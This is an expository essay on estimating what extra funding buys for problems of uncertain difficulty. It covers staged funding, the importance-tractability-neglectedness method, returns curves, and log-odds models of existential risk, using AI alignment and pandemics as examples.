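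Moorhouse lists partial success among the things the model leaves out, but this omission matters less than one might expect. Suppose that a tenth of the required effort already delivers a fifth of the benefit. The donor's $100 million could then help in two ways. It could complete the solution, which is worth the remaining four fifths, or it could reach the one-tenth mark of a problem that needs between $10 billion and $11 billion, which is worth one fifth. Each has a probability of 1.4%, so the gift is still worth 1.4% of the full benefit. Partial success does make a difference near the ends of the range. For example, it gives some value to the first $100 million, which otherwise has none.

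Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. Cotton-Barratt notes that when a question divides into smaller ones, one part may account for almost all of the difficulty. Suppose three of four parts cost $10 million each, while the fourth could cost anything from $100 million to $100 billion. After spending $30 million, researchers could truthfully report that three of the four parts are finished, though the chance of ever solving the whole problem would have barely changed. If nobody solves the fourth part, the other three may be worthless. The same problem affects *z*. If a field has spent $1 billion on the easy parts and almost nothing on the hard one, the model should start from the amount spent on the hard one.

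### Paying in stages

A funder can start a project and decide later whether to finish it. In an example from Pindyck (1992), *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, a project worth $2.80 when finished needs $1 now and has an even chance of needing another $4. A funder who must commit to finishing expects to pay $3 and lose 20 cents. But spending the first $1 both advances the project and reveals whether the other $4 is needed. If the funder can stop at that point, they pay $1 for an even chance of $2.80, an expected gain of 40 cents. For projects like this, Pindyck's rule is to continue as long as the expected cost of finishing stays below a critical figure, which is higher when the cost is more uncertain.

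*Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) sets out criteria for funding projects that a funder can review continually. According to Pindyck's summary, the early stages of a project can be worth paying for even when the whole project looks like a loss.

The saving can be much larger when the difficulty is uncertain by orders of magnitude. Suppose a foundation is the only funder of the $100 million to $100 billion problem, and solving it is worth $2 billion to the foundation because that is what 100 basis points would cost elsewhere. The expected cost of continuing until the problem is solved is $14.5 billion, so the foundation should refuse if it would have to commit to finishing. If it can stop at any time, it should continue past $100 million only while the next dollar's chance of success, multiplied by $2 billion, exceeds a dollar.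 That holds until total spending reaches about $354 million. Under this rule, the foundation has an 18% chance of solving the problem, worth $366 million, and expects to spend $326 million. The project is therefore worth starting, although the foundation should expect to abandon it about four times out of five.

Applying the rule requires planning beyond the next dollar. In this model, spending up to $100 million has no chance of success, so a foundation that considered only the immediate return would never start spending.

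Working in stages helps because the difficulty becomes clear only through doing the work. Pindyck contrasts this with costs that change whether or not any work is done. If a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today and is equally likely to cost $2 or $4 next year, buying now gains 20 cents, while waiting and buying only if the cost falls gains 60 cents on average. A funder who expects research tools to become much cheaper might have a similar reason to wait, but would have to weigh it against another year of unreduced risk.

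When a stage fails, it can be hard to tell whether the team chose a bad approach or the problem just needs more time. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who can spend resources to think of new approaches, each of which may be valid or flawed. The researcher doesn't know whether the problem is easy or hard, and even a valid approach takes longer to succeed on a hard problem. Returning to old approaches makes sense under this uncertainty, whereas a researcher who knew the difficulty would give each approach a fixed amount of effort and never return to it.

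In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and valid approaches succeed twice as fast if it is easy. After 1.06 units of time without success, the researcher switches to the second approach. By then the chance that the problem is hard has risen to 60%, and the chance that the first approach is valid has fallen to 41%. Once the second approach has failed for equally long, the chance of a hard problem rises to 69%. The first approach's chance of being valid also rises, to 43%, because its failure is weaker evidence against it if the problem is hard. The researcher then divides effort between the two for a while before trying a third. A funder who permanently closes every line of work that misses its first milestone could not return to an earlier approach in this way.

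Wu also finds that the researcher's persistence depends on whether a "hard" problem is slow to solve or impossible. If it is slow, the researcher never gives up on finding new approaches. After a long run of failures, the most likely explanation is that all the approaches so far were flawed. Work on flawed approaches reveals nothing about the problem, so the researcher's estimate of its difficulty gradually returns to its starting point. If "hard" means impossible, there is a maximum number of approaches worth trying. The model includes a cost for new approaches but not for continued work, so a funder who pays salaries every month still needs a stopping rule based on cost.

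Paying for results doesn't necessarily solve the problem of choosing approaches. In another part of the paper, an investor promises an entrepreneur a share of the prize. The entrepreneur bears the whole cost of coming up with new approaches but gets only part of the prize, and so stays with each approach too long. A foundation that can see what its grantees are working on could instead pay them to start new approaches.

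### How hard is AI alignment?

People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, disagree about its difficulty by several orders of magnitude. *How hard a problem is alignment?* compares alignment with earlier efforts, using rough estimates from chatbots. Making steam engines reasonably safe took perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took about 3.5 million. Alignment has received an estimated 3,600 to 27,000 person-years so far, with a middle estimate of about 10,000. The author guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done, which would make alignment harder than steam engine safety but easier than Apollo.

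If 10% done means that a tenth of the effort has been spent, the required total is 100,000 person-years. Suppose that other people will contribute 50,000 before it is too late, and a funder can add 10,000. If the required total is treated as exactly 100,000, the addition is worthless, but it would be decisive if the others were going to reach 95,000. If the required total is instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10,000 to 1 million, the addition raises the chance of success by 4.0 percentage points in the first case and 2.2 in the second.

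Suppose others will put 50,000 person-years into alignment and a funder could pay for 10,000 more. A funder who is convinced that alignment is like steam engine safety should not give, because the others will solve it anyway. A funder who is convinced that it is like Apollo should not give either, because 60,000 person-years won't come close. The case for giving comes from the possibilities in between. A funder who assigns a 25% probability to each of these views, and spreads the other 50% evenly on a logarithmic scale from 30,000 to 3.3 million person-years, should expect the extra 10,000 to raise the chance of solving alignment by 1.9 percentage points.

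One reader objected that a person-year now achieves more than it did in the age of steam, because research spreads faster and tools are better. The author agreed but replied that the 10% figure rests mostly on progress in the last five years or so, which those advantages had already sped up. In the log-uniform model, counting every person-year as three leaves the gain unchanged, as long as the totals with and without the funder stay within the range. The others' 50,000 person-years become 150,000 and the funder's 10,000 become 30,000, so the funder still increases the total by a fifth.

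The objection that could change the answer is that alignment needs a new kind of idea, to which most current work contributes nothing. The essay's author doubts this but can't rule it out. Suppose the missing idea belongs to a line of research that has had only 200 person-years of work, and finding it will take between 200 and 20,000 in total. Another 1,000 person-years on that line would raise the chance of finding the idea by 39 percentage points. Adding the same 1,000 to the 50,000 already spent on mainstream work would raise the chance of success by only 0.4 points, if the total required is again between 10,000 and 1 million. The neglected line is therefore the better choice if it has more than about a 1 in 90 chance of being the right one. But the funder would also need to find enough people able to do the work, and there may be very few in the most abstract areas.

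## Estimating marginal value from the size and funding of a whole problem

A foundation deciding whether to fund work on engineered pandemics or nuclear war can't estimate the value of every possible project, because each field has hundreds and nobody has proposed most of them. Many donors instead use the importance-tractability-neglectedness (ITN) method, which estimates the value of an extra dollar from how large the whole problem is, how easy it is to make progress on, and how much money it already gets.

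### Three ratios

Each factor is a ratio:

- importance = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in funding
- neglectedness = percentage increase in funding / extra dollar

Multiplying them cancels the middle terms and leaves good done per extra dollar. Cotton-Barratt (2016) writes the same product in calculus. If *V* is value, *S* is the share of the problem solved and *R* is total funding, then:

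d*V*/d*R* = d*V*/d*S* × d*S*/(d*R*/*R*) × 1/*R*

The last term is one divided by total funding, so a problem with a tenth of the money is ten times as neglected.

The table below uses Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next hundred years, about 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. The figures for funding and tractability are hypothetical. Solving a problem here means eliminating the existential risk it poses.

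| | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 300 basis points | 10 basis points |
| Importance, per 1% solved | 3 basis points | 0.1 basis points |
| Tractability, per 1% more funding | 0.1% solved | 0.1% solved |
| Total funding | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Cost of 1% more funding | $10 million | $1 million |
| Price per basis point | $33 million | $100 million |

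Pandemics are 30 times as important as nuclear war but only a tenth as neglected, so if the two are equally tractable, an extra dollar does three times as much good on pandemics. The dollar would do more good on nuclear war if that problem were more than three times as tractable.

A problem can score badly on this estimate of marginal value and still deserve a large share of the world's money. Cotton-Barratt suggests that climate change may be an example, because the world should perhaps spend a great deal on it in total but already spends so much that the next dollar may do more elsewhere.

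The multiplication is true by definition for any response curve, so, as Moorhouse points out, we can't learn anything about future work from it alone. It also can't be used for a problem with no funding, because the first dollar would be an infinite percentage increase. The method helps only when the separate factors are easier to guess than their product.

Oehlsen (2024) explains in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* that Open Philanthropy uses the three criteria as proxies where estimating cost-effectiveness directly would be too hard or too prone to error. Her example is lead poisoning, which causes the loss of about 22 million years of healthy life annually and had received about $10 million a year in philanthropic funding. That is 45 cents for each year lost, around a hundredth of the figure for malaria or tuberculosis. Tractability was harder to judge, and the best evidence came from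 individual successes, such as a campaign in Bangladesh that cut the share of turmeric samples containing lead from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021. Oehlsen says that tractability is usually the hardest criterion to assess and that many causes fall in a vague middle range.

### Why each doubling might buy the same progress

To predict the effect of more funding, users of the method usually assume that importance and tractability stay constant. Progress then rises with the logarithm of total funding, so each doubling produces the same amount of progress, and marginal value is inversely proportional to total funding. In the pandemic example, increasing funding from $1 billion to $2 billion solves 6.9% of the problem, or about 21 basis points. The next 21 basis points cost another $2 billion, and the 21 after that cost another $4 billion.

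For a single problem of unknown difficulty, the same curve describes expected progress, averaged over how difficult the funder thinks the problem might be. Actual progress comes in one jump, when the problem is solved. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *The law of logarithmic returns* that in a field of many separate problems, actual progress should roughly follow the curve too.

Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, and solving a hard one is no more valuable than solving an easy one. If researchers start with the easiest, they solve the first ten for $10 million. The next ten cost another $100 million, and the last ten another $1 billion. Each roughly tenfold increase in total spending buys ten more solutions. This pattern holds only if difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude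 and no single solution is worth far more than the rest.

Cotton-Barratt also checks what happens if researchers can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them equally. In his example, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Logarithmic returns would halve the marginal value between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort, but in this model it falls only by a factor of about 1.4. With 200 problems the factor is 1.9, much closer to two. He doubts the discrepancy matters much in practice, because it comes from the model running out of problems, and real fields tend to find new ones. He expects the approximation to be worst at the very start and end of a field.

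Some data fit the theory that returns are logarithmic. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, though Cotton-Barratt notes that the exhaustion of easy discoveries may not be the only cause. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that in mature scientific fields the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors. In new fields it grew with the square root of the total, so four times as many contributors meant twice as many first-rate ones.

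Where progress is measurable, researchers can estimate tractability from past data. If medical research funding grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase adds about 0.6 months, and a doubling adds about 14 months. This assumes that research caused the whole gain. Nobody can observe how far existential risk fell last decade, so any estimate of its tractability is a judgement.

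### What the choice of curve does to a large budget

Logarithmic returns belong to a family called isoelastic curves, on which marginal value is proportional to *R*<sup>−η</sup>. An exponent η (eta) of 0 gives a straight line, 0.5 gives the square root and 1 gives the logarithm. *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause prioritization framework* (Favaloro and Berger, 2021) explains how Open Philanthropy compares its grants in global health. Open Philanthropy used an exponent of 0.375 for the opportunities that GiveWell finds, so it expected a doubling of funding to cut their marginal value by 23%, compared with 50% under logarithmic returns.

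The exponent also implies how many slightly worse opportunities exist. If a funder halves the benefit per dollar it requires, total spending can rise to about 6.3 times its previous level with an exponent of 0.375, but only to twice that level with logarithmic returns.

For a small gift the exponent hardly matters. Starting from $1 billion, another $10 million for pandemics buys about 0.3 basis points on every curve in the family. A tenfold increase in the budget is different:

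| Curve | Extra risk reduction from $10 billion instead of $1 billion | Price of the next basis point at $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (η = 0) | 270 basis points | $33 million |
| GiveWell's exponent (η = 0.375) | 154 | $79 million |
| Square root (η = 0.5) | 130 | $105 million |
| Logarithmic (η = 1) | 69 | $333 million |

If the funder could buy basis points of risk reduction elsewhere for $100 million each, it should stop funding this problem when total spending reaches $3 billion on the logarithmic curve, or about $19 billion with GiveWell's exponent. All of these curves keep rising after the risk reaches zero. With GiveWell's exponent, a total of about $24 billion would eliminate all 300 basis points of risk, which is hard to believe.

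The right exponent depends on what the money buys. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, contrast a charity that distributes bednets with one that researches malaria treatments. In their illustration, the bednet charity's first extra $10 million does 1,100 times as much good as giving the money to people who earn $50,000 a year, and its next $10 million does 1,000 times as much. The figures for the research charity are 2,000 and 500, because there may be too few qualified researchers to hire. Open Philanthropy expects returns to research and advocacy to be closer to logarithmic. Much work on existential risk is research or advocacy, so η near 1 is a reasonable starting guess, though returns to stockpiling protective masks would fall more slowly, as they do for bednets.

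### Can tractability differ by more than a hundredfold?

Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that saying one problem could be 100 times as tractable as another is a much bolder claim than it sounds. Someone might make this claim about problem B in response to hearing that problem A is 300 times as important.

Kwa's baseline is a problem that one doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. For example, a thousand times the resources would give humanity much better than a 10% chance of starting a Mars colony. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but few important and neglected problems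 are that tractable. Most problems worth considering therefore have between a 1% and a 100% chance of being solved by one doubling.

If Kwa is right, importance and neglectedness mostly determine how problems rank. But the argument assumes logarithmic returns, and it excludes both problems that are impossible or that nobody knows how to approach, such as teleportation, and problems with a known, steady cost. Clearing rubbish from a garden, for example, costs about the same per bag from start to finish, so the amount already spent does little to predict what the next dollar will achieve.

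A reader of Kwa's essay called logarithmic returns an "ignorance prior", a starting assumption for people who know nothing about a problem's structure. But when Covid appeared, it was clear that raising vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would achieve almost nothing, because neither sum could pay to reach billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have achieved much more.

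Work can also do harm. Another reader recalled Luke Muehlhauser saying that almost all the AI interventions he looks into, mainly in governance, are as likely to do net harm as net good. The expected tractability of such work could therefore be close to zero or negative, which is outside Kwa's range.

### Drawing the problem's boundaries

An evaluator can define a problem broadly or narrowly without changing the answer, as long as the definition is the same for every factor. For example, fewer than 10% of people are undernourished, so the problem of feeding everyone is over 90% solved. If the evaluator redefines the problem as feeding the people who still go hungry, solving 1% of it is worth about a tenth as much, but the same programme solves about ten times the percentage. Errors arise when an evaluator uses the broad definition for one factor and the narrow one for another.

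One such error is to use the importance of the whole problem when the available approach can solve only part of it. Suppose better vaccines could remove at most 60 of the 300 basis points of pandemic risk, and doubling vaccine funding would achieve 10% of that reduction. The doubling would remove 6 basis points, but an evaluator who applied the 10% to the whole problem would estimate 30. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, since even perfect technical research on alignment may leave risks from developers who ignore it.

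Assuming that tractability varies by at most a factor of 100 can also mislead an evaluator who widens the problem. Ord's estimate of the risk from asteroids is a hundredth of a basis point. Suppose an evaluator relabels the problem "threats from space" and adds speculative dangers that total 10 basis points, which nobody funds or knows how to reduce. Importance rises a thousandfold and total funding stays the same, but tractability falls a thousandfold, because the next dollar still buys the same telescope time. If the evaluator assumes that tractability has fallen by at most a factor of 100, asteroid detection looks ten times as good as before. Widening a problem is legitimate when some project helps across the whole of it, but then the evaluator should assess that project.

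Mismatched boundaries can also make a problem look more neglected than it is. Suppose charities dedicated to preventing extinction-level pandemics spend $50 million, while governments and companies spend another $950 million on work that lowers the same risk. Anyone who counts all 300 basis points but only the charities' $50 million will estimate a price of $1.7 million per basis point instead of $33 million. This mistake is especially likely in estimates for improving government decision-making, because so much of the useful work is done under other names.

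Evaluators can rarely count all the money spent on a problem, so they often compare partial totals, such as one year's philanthropic spending. Oehlsen's figures for lead leave out private investment and basic research into how lead causes harm. The comparison with malaria is fair if the omitted share is similar for both problems, but misleading if only one gets most of its money from uncounted sources. A single year's total is also a poor guide when funding is rising fast.

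### Two puzzles in a box

Even with consistent boundaries, multiplying three best guesses can give the wrong answer. Moorhouse imagines a mastermind with two puzzles. One pays $1,000 but has at most a 0.1% chance of being solved in an hour. The other pays $1 and has at least a 99% chance. The mastermind flips a coin to decide which puzzle to put in a box. The average reward is $500.50 and the average chance of success is about a half, so multiplying them values an hour's work at about $250. The hour is actually worth about $1, because the large reward comes only with the puzzle that is nearly impossible.

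The average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the factors are uncorrelated. In AI safety, risk and tractability may well be correlated. Suppose a funder considers two views equally likely. On the first, alignment is hard, existential risk from AI is 30%, and doubling the work removes 1% of that risk. On the second, alignment is easy, the risk is 1%, and doubling the work removes 30% of it. On both views, doubling the work reduces existential risk by 30 basis points. Multiplying the average risk of 15.5% by the average tractability of 15.5% gives 240 basis points, eight times the correct figure.

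Neglectedness can also make a problem less tractable. One reader of Kwa's essay had studied adaptation to extreme heat and found no organisations to fund. The lack of spending made the problem look promising, but it also meant there was nobody to do the work.

Uncertainty about total funding can also distort the estimate, because neglectedness is one divided by the total. If a field's funding is equally likely to be $100 million or $10 billion, its average funding is about $5 billion, but its average neglectedness is the same as that of a field with $198 million. Using $5 billion would therefore undervalue an extra dollar by a factor of about 25. The remedy in all these cases is to calculate the full product under each possibility and average the results.

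### When to estimate the project directly

The method works best for quick comparisons of similar, well-defined problems, such as malaria and diabetes. Before relying on it for anything more speculative, an evaluator can try to describe which teams would grow if the field's funding doubled, what they would work on, and how that work would reduce the risk. If nobody can do this, the tractability figure is unsupported.

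The evaluator can also test the estimate by widening or narrowing the problem, re-estimating all three factors, and comparing the results. If the value of the next dollar changes a lot, the factors don't match. For a budget that would multiply the field's funding, the evaluator needs to repeat the calculation with the exponent η at 0.375 and at 1. If the decision depends on η, the evaluator needs to know what the later money would buy. For all-or-nothing problems, Moorhouse recommends estimating the value of a solution and the chance that the extra effort brings it about.

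There is less reason to estimate value from the whole field when there is a specific project to assess. Open Philanthropy's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) describes rough models in which staff compare a grant's expected benefits with its estimated costs. Suppose a $30 million project has a 20% chance of getting governments to adopt a pandemic warning system that would cut the 300 basis points of risk by 1%, or 3 basis points. The expected reduction is 0.6 basis points, at a cost of $50 million per basis point. If a system adopted through the project would have had a one-in-three chance of being adopted anyway, the cost rises to $75 million per basis point.

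The ITN estimate for the same field was $33 million. A gap of this size isn't worrying, since Open Philanthropy said in 2021 that it wasn't confident its own rough calculations were within a factor of two of the truth. If the direct estimate had been $1 billion, the evaluator would need to find out whether the project was unusually poor or the tractability figure for the whole field was too high.

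## How the chance of catastrophe changes what extra effort buys

Under the ITN method, a higher estimate of a risk usually makes work on it look more valuable. If the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe rises from 20% to 90% and the other figures stay the same, an extra dollar appears to remove 4.5 times as much risk. That calculation holds tractability constant, but if catastrophe is 90% likely, the problem may be so hard that an extra dollar achieves less than it would at 20%.

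### Three ways effort might act on risk

Suppose a safety programme would lower existential risk from 20% to 19%. An evaluator can predict its effect at a different starting risk only by assuming how effort affects risk.

The simplest assumption is that the programme removes a fixed number of percentage points, so it would also lower a 50% risk to 49%. This fits a programme that closes off one route to catastrophe, if that route adds one percentage point to the total risk however high the total is.

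Alternatively, the programme might remove a fixed share of the risk, here a twentieth, lowering a 50% risk to 47.5%. This assumption fits a catastrophe that happens only if several things go wrong in turn, because halving the chance of any one of them halves the chance of catastrophe. The economist Charles Jones uses a version of this assumption to model how much a society should spend on AI risk.

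Effort might instead add a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds of survival (the log-odds), which multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe, so a 20% risk means odds of 4 to 1. Lowering the risk from 20% to 19% raises the odds from 4 to about 4.26, an increase of 6.6%. If the risk were 50%, the same 6.6% increase in the odds would lower it to 48.4%.

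| Starting risk | Basis points bought, fixed points | Fixed share | Fixed log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 20% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 100 | 250 | 159 |
| 99% | 100 | 495 | 6.5 |

Someone who thinks catastrophe is 99% likely would value the programme about 76 times as highly under the fixed-share assumption as under the fixed log-odds assumption. At 1%, those two assumptions give nearly the same value, while the fixed-points assumption implausibly implies that the programme would eliminate the risk.

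When catastrophe can be prevented only by solving a problem in time, each assumption also corresponds to a belief about the problem's difficulty, meaning the total effort needed to solve it. If the difficulty is log-uniform between $100 million and $100 billion, each doubling of total effort within that range adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. If it follows a Pareto distribution in which each tenfold increase in total effort has an even chance of solving a still-unsolved problem, each doubling removes about 19% of the remaining risk. If the logarithm of the difficulty follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal one, each doubling adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of success. A funder who finds the three assumptions too abstract can instead ask which spread of difficulties seems most plausible.

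### The logistic case

If *p* is the chance of survival, the log-odds are ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*). A small rise in *p* increases the first term by the rise divided by *p*, and reduces the second by the rise divided by 1 − *p*. Altogether, the log-odds go up by the rise divided by *p*(1 − *p*). So if a unit of effort adds *k* to the log-odds:

marginal gain in *p* = *k* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The formula gives the same answer if *p* stands for the chance of catastrophe, except that effort then lowers *p*. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at 50%, 0.16 at 20% and 0.0099 at either 1% or 99%, so a small effort reduces the risk about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% or 99%. Raising the estimate of AI risk from 20% to 90% cuts the value of the next dollar by 44%, whereas the ITN evaluator expected that value to rise to 4.5 times its original level.

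Larger efforts follow the same pattern. The table shows what happens when the odds of survival double.

| Risk before | Risk after | Basis points bought | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.0% | 98 | 1% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 1,667 | 33% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 889 | 44% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 50 | 50% |

Doubling the odds of survival nearly halves the risk of catastrophe when that risk is small, but when catastrophe is almost certain, it nearly doubles a tiny chance of survival and leaves most of the risk in place.

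Returns increase until the risk falls to 50%, and diminish after that. From a starting risk of 99%, the first doubling of the odds of survival adds 1 percentage point to the chance of survival, but the seventh adds 17 and brings it to 56%. A funder who can pay for one doubling therefore adds 1 point if nobody else pays for more, but 17 points if other people are going to achieve six doublings anyway. For this reason, the *p* in the formula should be the risk expected after everyone else has done their part. A pessimist who instead uses the risk if all work stopped today will undervalue the next project.

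### Scoring work in log-odds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the logistic curve in 2017 to explain why some projects aren't worth rescuing. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional security expert discusses a drone company that faces odds of 1,000,000 to 1 against building a secure system. Tactful advice might improve those odds to 200,000 to 1, which would multiply the chance of success by five but add only 0.0004 percentage points. The same fivefold improvement in odds would raise a 15% chance to 47%.

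By 2022, Yudkowsky thought that humanity was near the bottom of the curve, with a chance of surviving advanced AI that rounded to 0%. He proposed that people keep working to raise that chance, and score their work by how much it adds to humanity's log-odds of survival. On this measure, doubling a tiny chance counts for about as much as raising a 50% chance to 67%.

The proposal was partly about motivation. Yudkowsky had seen people respond to bad prospects by assuming something convenient, such as that a doubtful scheme would work, on the grounds that everyone was doomed otherwise. Anyone who does this repeatedly ends up planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. If three independent assumptions each have a 10% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 1 in 1,000. Yudkowsky also expected that if humanity survives, it will be through unforeseen good luck, which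 people could take advantage of only if they had already made real progress.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's empirical claims but liked his use of log-odds as a unit, and gave a mathematical argument for it. Suppose humanity survives if the quality of its alignment research exceeds some threshold *T*, and that this quality is uncertain, following a logistic distribution with mean *m* and spread *s*. The log-odds of success are then (*m* − *T*)/*s*. Research that raises *m* by one unit adds 1/*s* to the log-odds, wherever the threshold is. Optimists and pessimists who disagree only about *T* should therefore agree on how many log-odds a piece of research is worth.

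Christiano illustrated this with an optimist who puts the risk at 20% and a pessimist who puts it at 99%. A spectacular research success might lower the optimist's estimate to 10% and the pessimist's to 98%. The optimist would then think the research had removed half the risk, and the pessimist only about 1% of it, a 50-fold difference. But they would nearly agree on how much it improved the odds of survival, by a factor of 2.25 for the optimist and about 2.0 for the pessimist. This argument assumes that both have the same *s*. Someone who thinks research quality is very unpredictable will estimate that the same work adds fewer log-odds.

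If progress is measured in log-odds, maximising it can conflict with maximising the chance of survival. One reader of Yudkowsky's proposal compared a certain 0.5% chance of survival to a gamble that leads to either 0.1% or 1% with equal probability. The gamble is better because it gives a 0.55% chance overall, but it scores lower because its average log-odds are those of a 0.32% chance. The same flaw could make people avoid useful information. If humanity's chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, and so 0.55% overall, finding out which would make nobody less safe, but it would lower the average score from the log-odds of 0.55% to those of 0.32%.

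Yudkowsky replied that absolute probability is what counts in the long run, and that log-odds are a short-term guide for people whose chances are still very low. He compared these people to gamblers who expect many more bets and so stake only a fraction of their money each time. This defence holds only if most future opportunities multiply the odds. If a single bold project could add 5 percentage points to almost any starting probability, log-odds would be a bad guide to whether to risk small gains for it.

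The unit works well for a funder comparing projects that have predictable effects on a single risk. A project that doubles the odds of surviving AI is better than one that raises them by half, whatever the starting risk. The unit doesn't work for comparing projects across different risks. If the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics is 3%, as Ord estimates, doubling the odds of avoiding one lowers the risk by 148 basis points. Doubling the odds of avoiding a 50% risk lowers it by over 11 times as much.

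### Other curves are possible

Nobody has shown that effort changes log-odds by a constant amount. In *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, Howes (2021) looked for a scale on which every step down in extinction risk would deserve the same spending. He notes that statisticians use log-odds mostly for mathematical convenience, which is no evidence that they describe the world better than another scale. He also asks whether halving a 50% risk is worth more than halving a 1% risk. For a single danger and a fixed reward for survival, halving the 50% risk is worth 50 times as much, but the comparison changes if the risk recurs every year.

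Gan (2026) uses a different curve in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of an AI company that divides its computing power between making its models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and its hazard rate is the chance that it happens in a given month if it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard over the whole period adds up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>, so a 75% risk corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. Safety research builds knowledge that scales down all later hazard.

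In Gan's main scenario, diverting a given amount of computing power from customers to safety lowers the risk from 75% to 51%. The same diversion lowers a 25% risk to 14%. Both results imply that *H* falls by just under half. An effort that lowered 75% to 51% would lower 25% to 17% under the fixed-share assumption and to about 10% under fixed log-odds, so Gan's curve lies between the two.

The difference is greatest for pessimists. Halving *H* lowers a 99% risk to 90%, while doubling the odds of survival lowers it only to 98%. Either change lowers a 20% risk to about 11%. On Gan's assumption, the gain from a small proportional cut in hazard peaks when the risk is about 63%. At higher risks, it declines more slowly than the logistic model predicts. It is unknown which curve is closer to the truth. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan points out that nobody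 has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

### When the outcome may already be settled

Even under the logistic model, a best guess of 50% doesn't guarantee that effort will have much effect. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), by Fin Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato, gives the example of a campaigner who sees even odds that a city council will pass a bill. If the council members are undecided, lobbying them could easily change the result. But perhaps the members will follow the mayor, who has already decided, and the campaigner is uncertain only about what the mayor chose. Lobbying the members would then be much less useful.

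Their hidden-difficulty model applies this idea to humanity's future. It distinguishes the odds a person would give from the objective chance of a good outcome, which Moorhouse pictures as the share of successes among many copies of today's world with unnoticeably different starting conditions. Effort adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the objective chance, so the gain is *k* × *p*(1 − *p*), as before. Moorhouse calls this gain movability. Someone who doesn't know *p* has to average over the possibilities. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) is the average of *p* minus the average of *p*<sup>2</sup>, and the average of *p*<sup>2</sup> is the square of the mean plus the variance. Therefore:

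expected movability = *k* × [mean × (1 − mean) − variance]

If a person is certain that the objective chance of survival is 50%, the variance is zero and the figure in brackets is 0.25. If they think the chance is equally likely to be 5% or 95%, the mean is still 50%, but the variance is 0.2025 and the figure falls to 0.0475. The same effort is then worth less than a fifth as much. Milder uncertainty reduces the value less. If they think every chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the figure is 0.167, one third lower than in the certain case.

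Uncertainty lowers expected movability only if the mean stays the same. For a pessimist, admitting some doubt can raise it. If someone is certain that humanity has a 1% chance of survival, expected movability is 0.0099. If they allow a one-in-ten possibility that the chance is 50%, it rises to 0.034, and about three quarters of that comes from the hopeful case. Yudkowsky's warning about convenient assumptions still applies, because the hopeful case must keep its weight of one in ten. But a funder who wants to maximise the chance of survival should favour work that would help in that case, even though that work gets no extra credit under a log-odds score.

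Moorhouse is mainly interested in work on flourishing, which he defines as reaching a mostly great future if humanity survives. William MacAskill had previously argued, in a piece published by Forethought, that such work is neglected and has more room for improvement than work on survival. MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but expects the future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the value of the future is the chance of survival multiplied by the chance of flourishing, and these are 80% and 10%, a unit of effort on flourishing is worth 0.8 × 0.09, or 0.072, and a unit on survival is worth 0.1 × 0.16, or 0.016. Effort on flourishing is then worth 4.5 times as much, provided that effort moves the log-odds of both equally and that both chances are known with certainty.

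Moorhouse's best guess is that the objective chance of flourishing is probably close to zero, with roughly a 10% probability that it lies between 10% and 95% and a small peak near 100%. This uncertainty reduces the expected movability of flourishing by about 60% compared with being certain that the chance equals the distribution's mean. His reduction for survival is smaller because there is more evidence about it. Nuclear near misses suggest that survival was never guaranteed, and it's easy to imagine ways for humanity to survive, such as technological progress stalling near its current level. After both adjustments, the value of work on survival relative to work on flourishing roughly doubles. In the example above, that would cut the advantage of flourishing from 4.5 times to a little over 2.

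Moorhouse is cautious about these results. The distributions are his own guesses, and "survival" and "flourishing" may be too abstract to hold up as categories if people understood the situation better. How far effort moves the log-odds varies enormously between problems and can change as work on a single problem proceeds. He was struck by how small the reductions are, even for distributions that make the outcome look almost predetermined. When estimates are this uncertain, a factor of two changes little, and he recommends paying most attention to the merits of particular projects.

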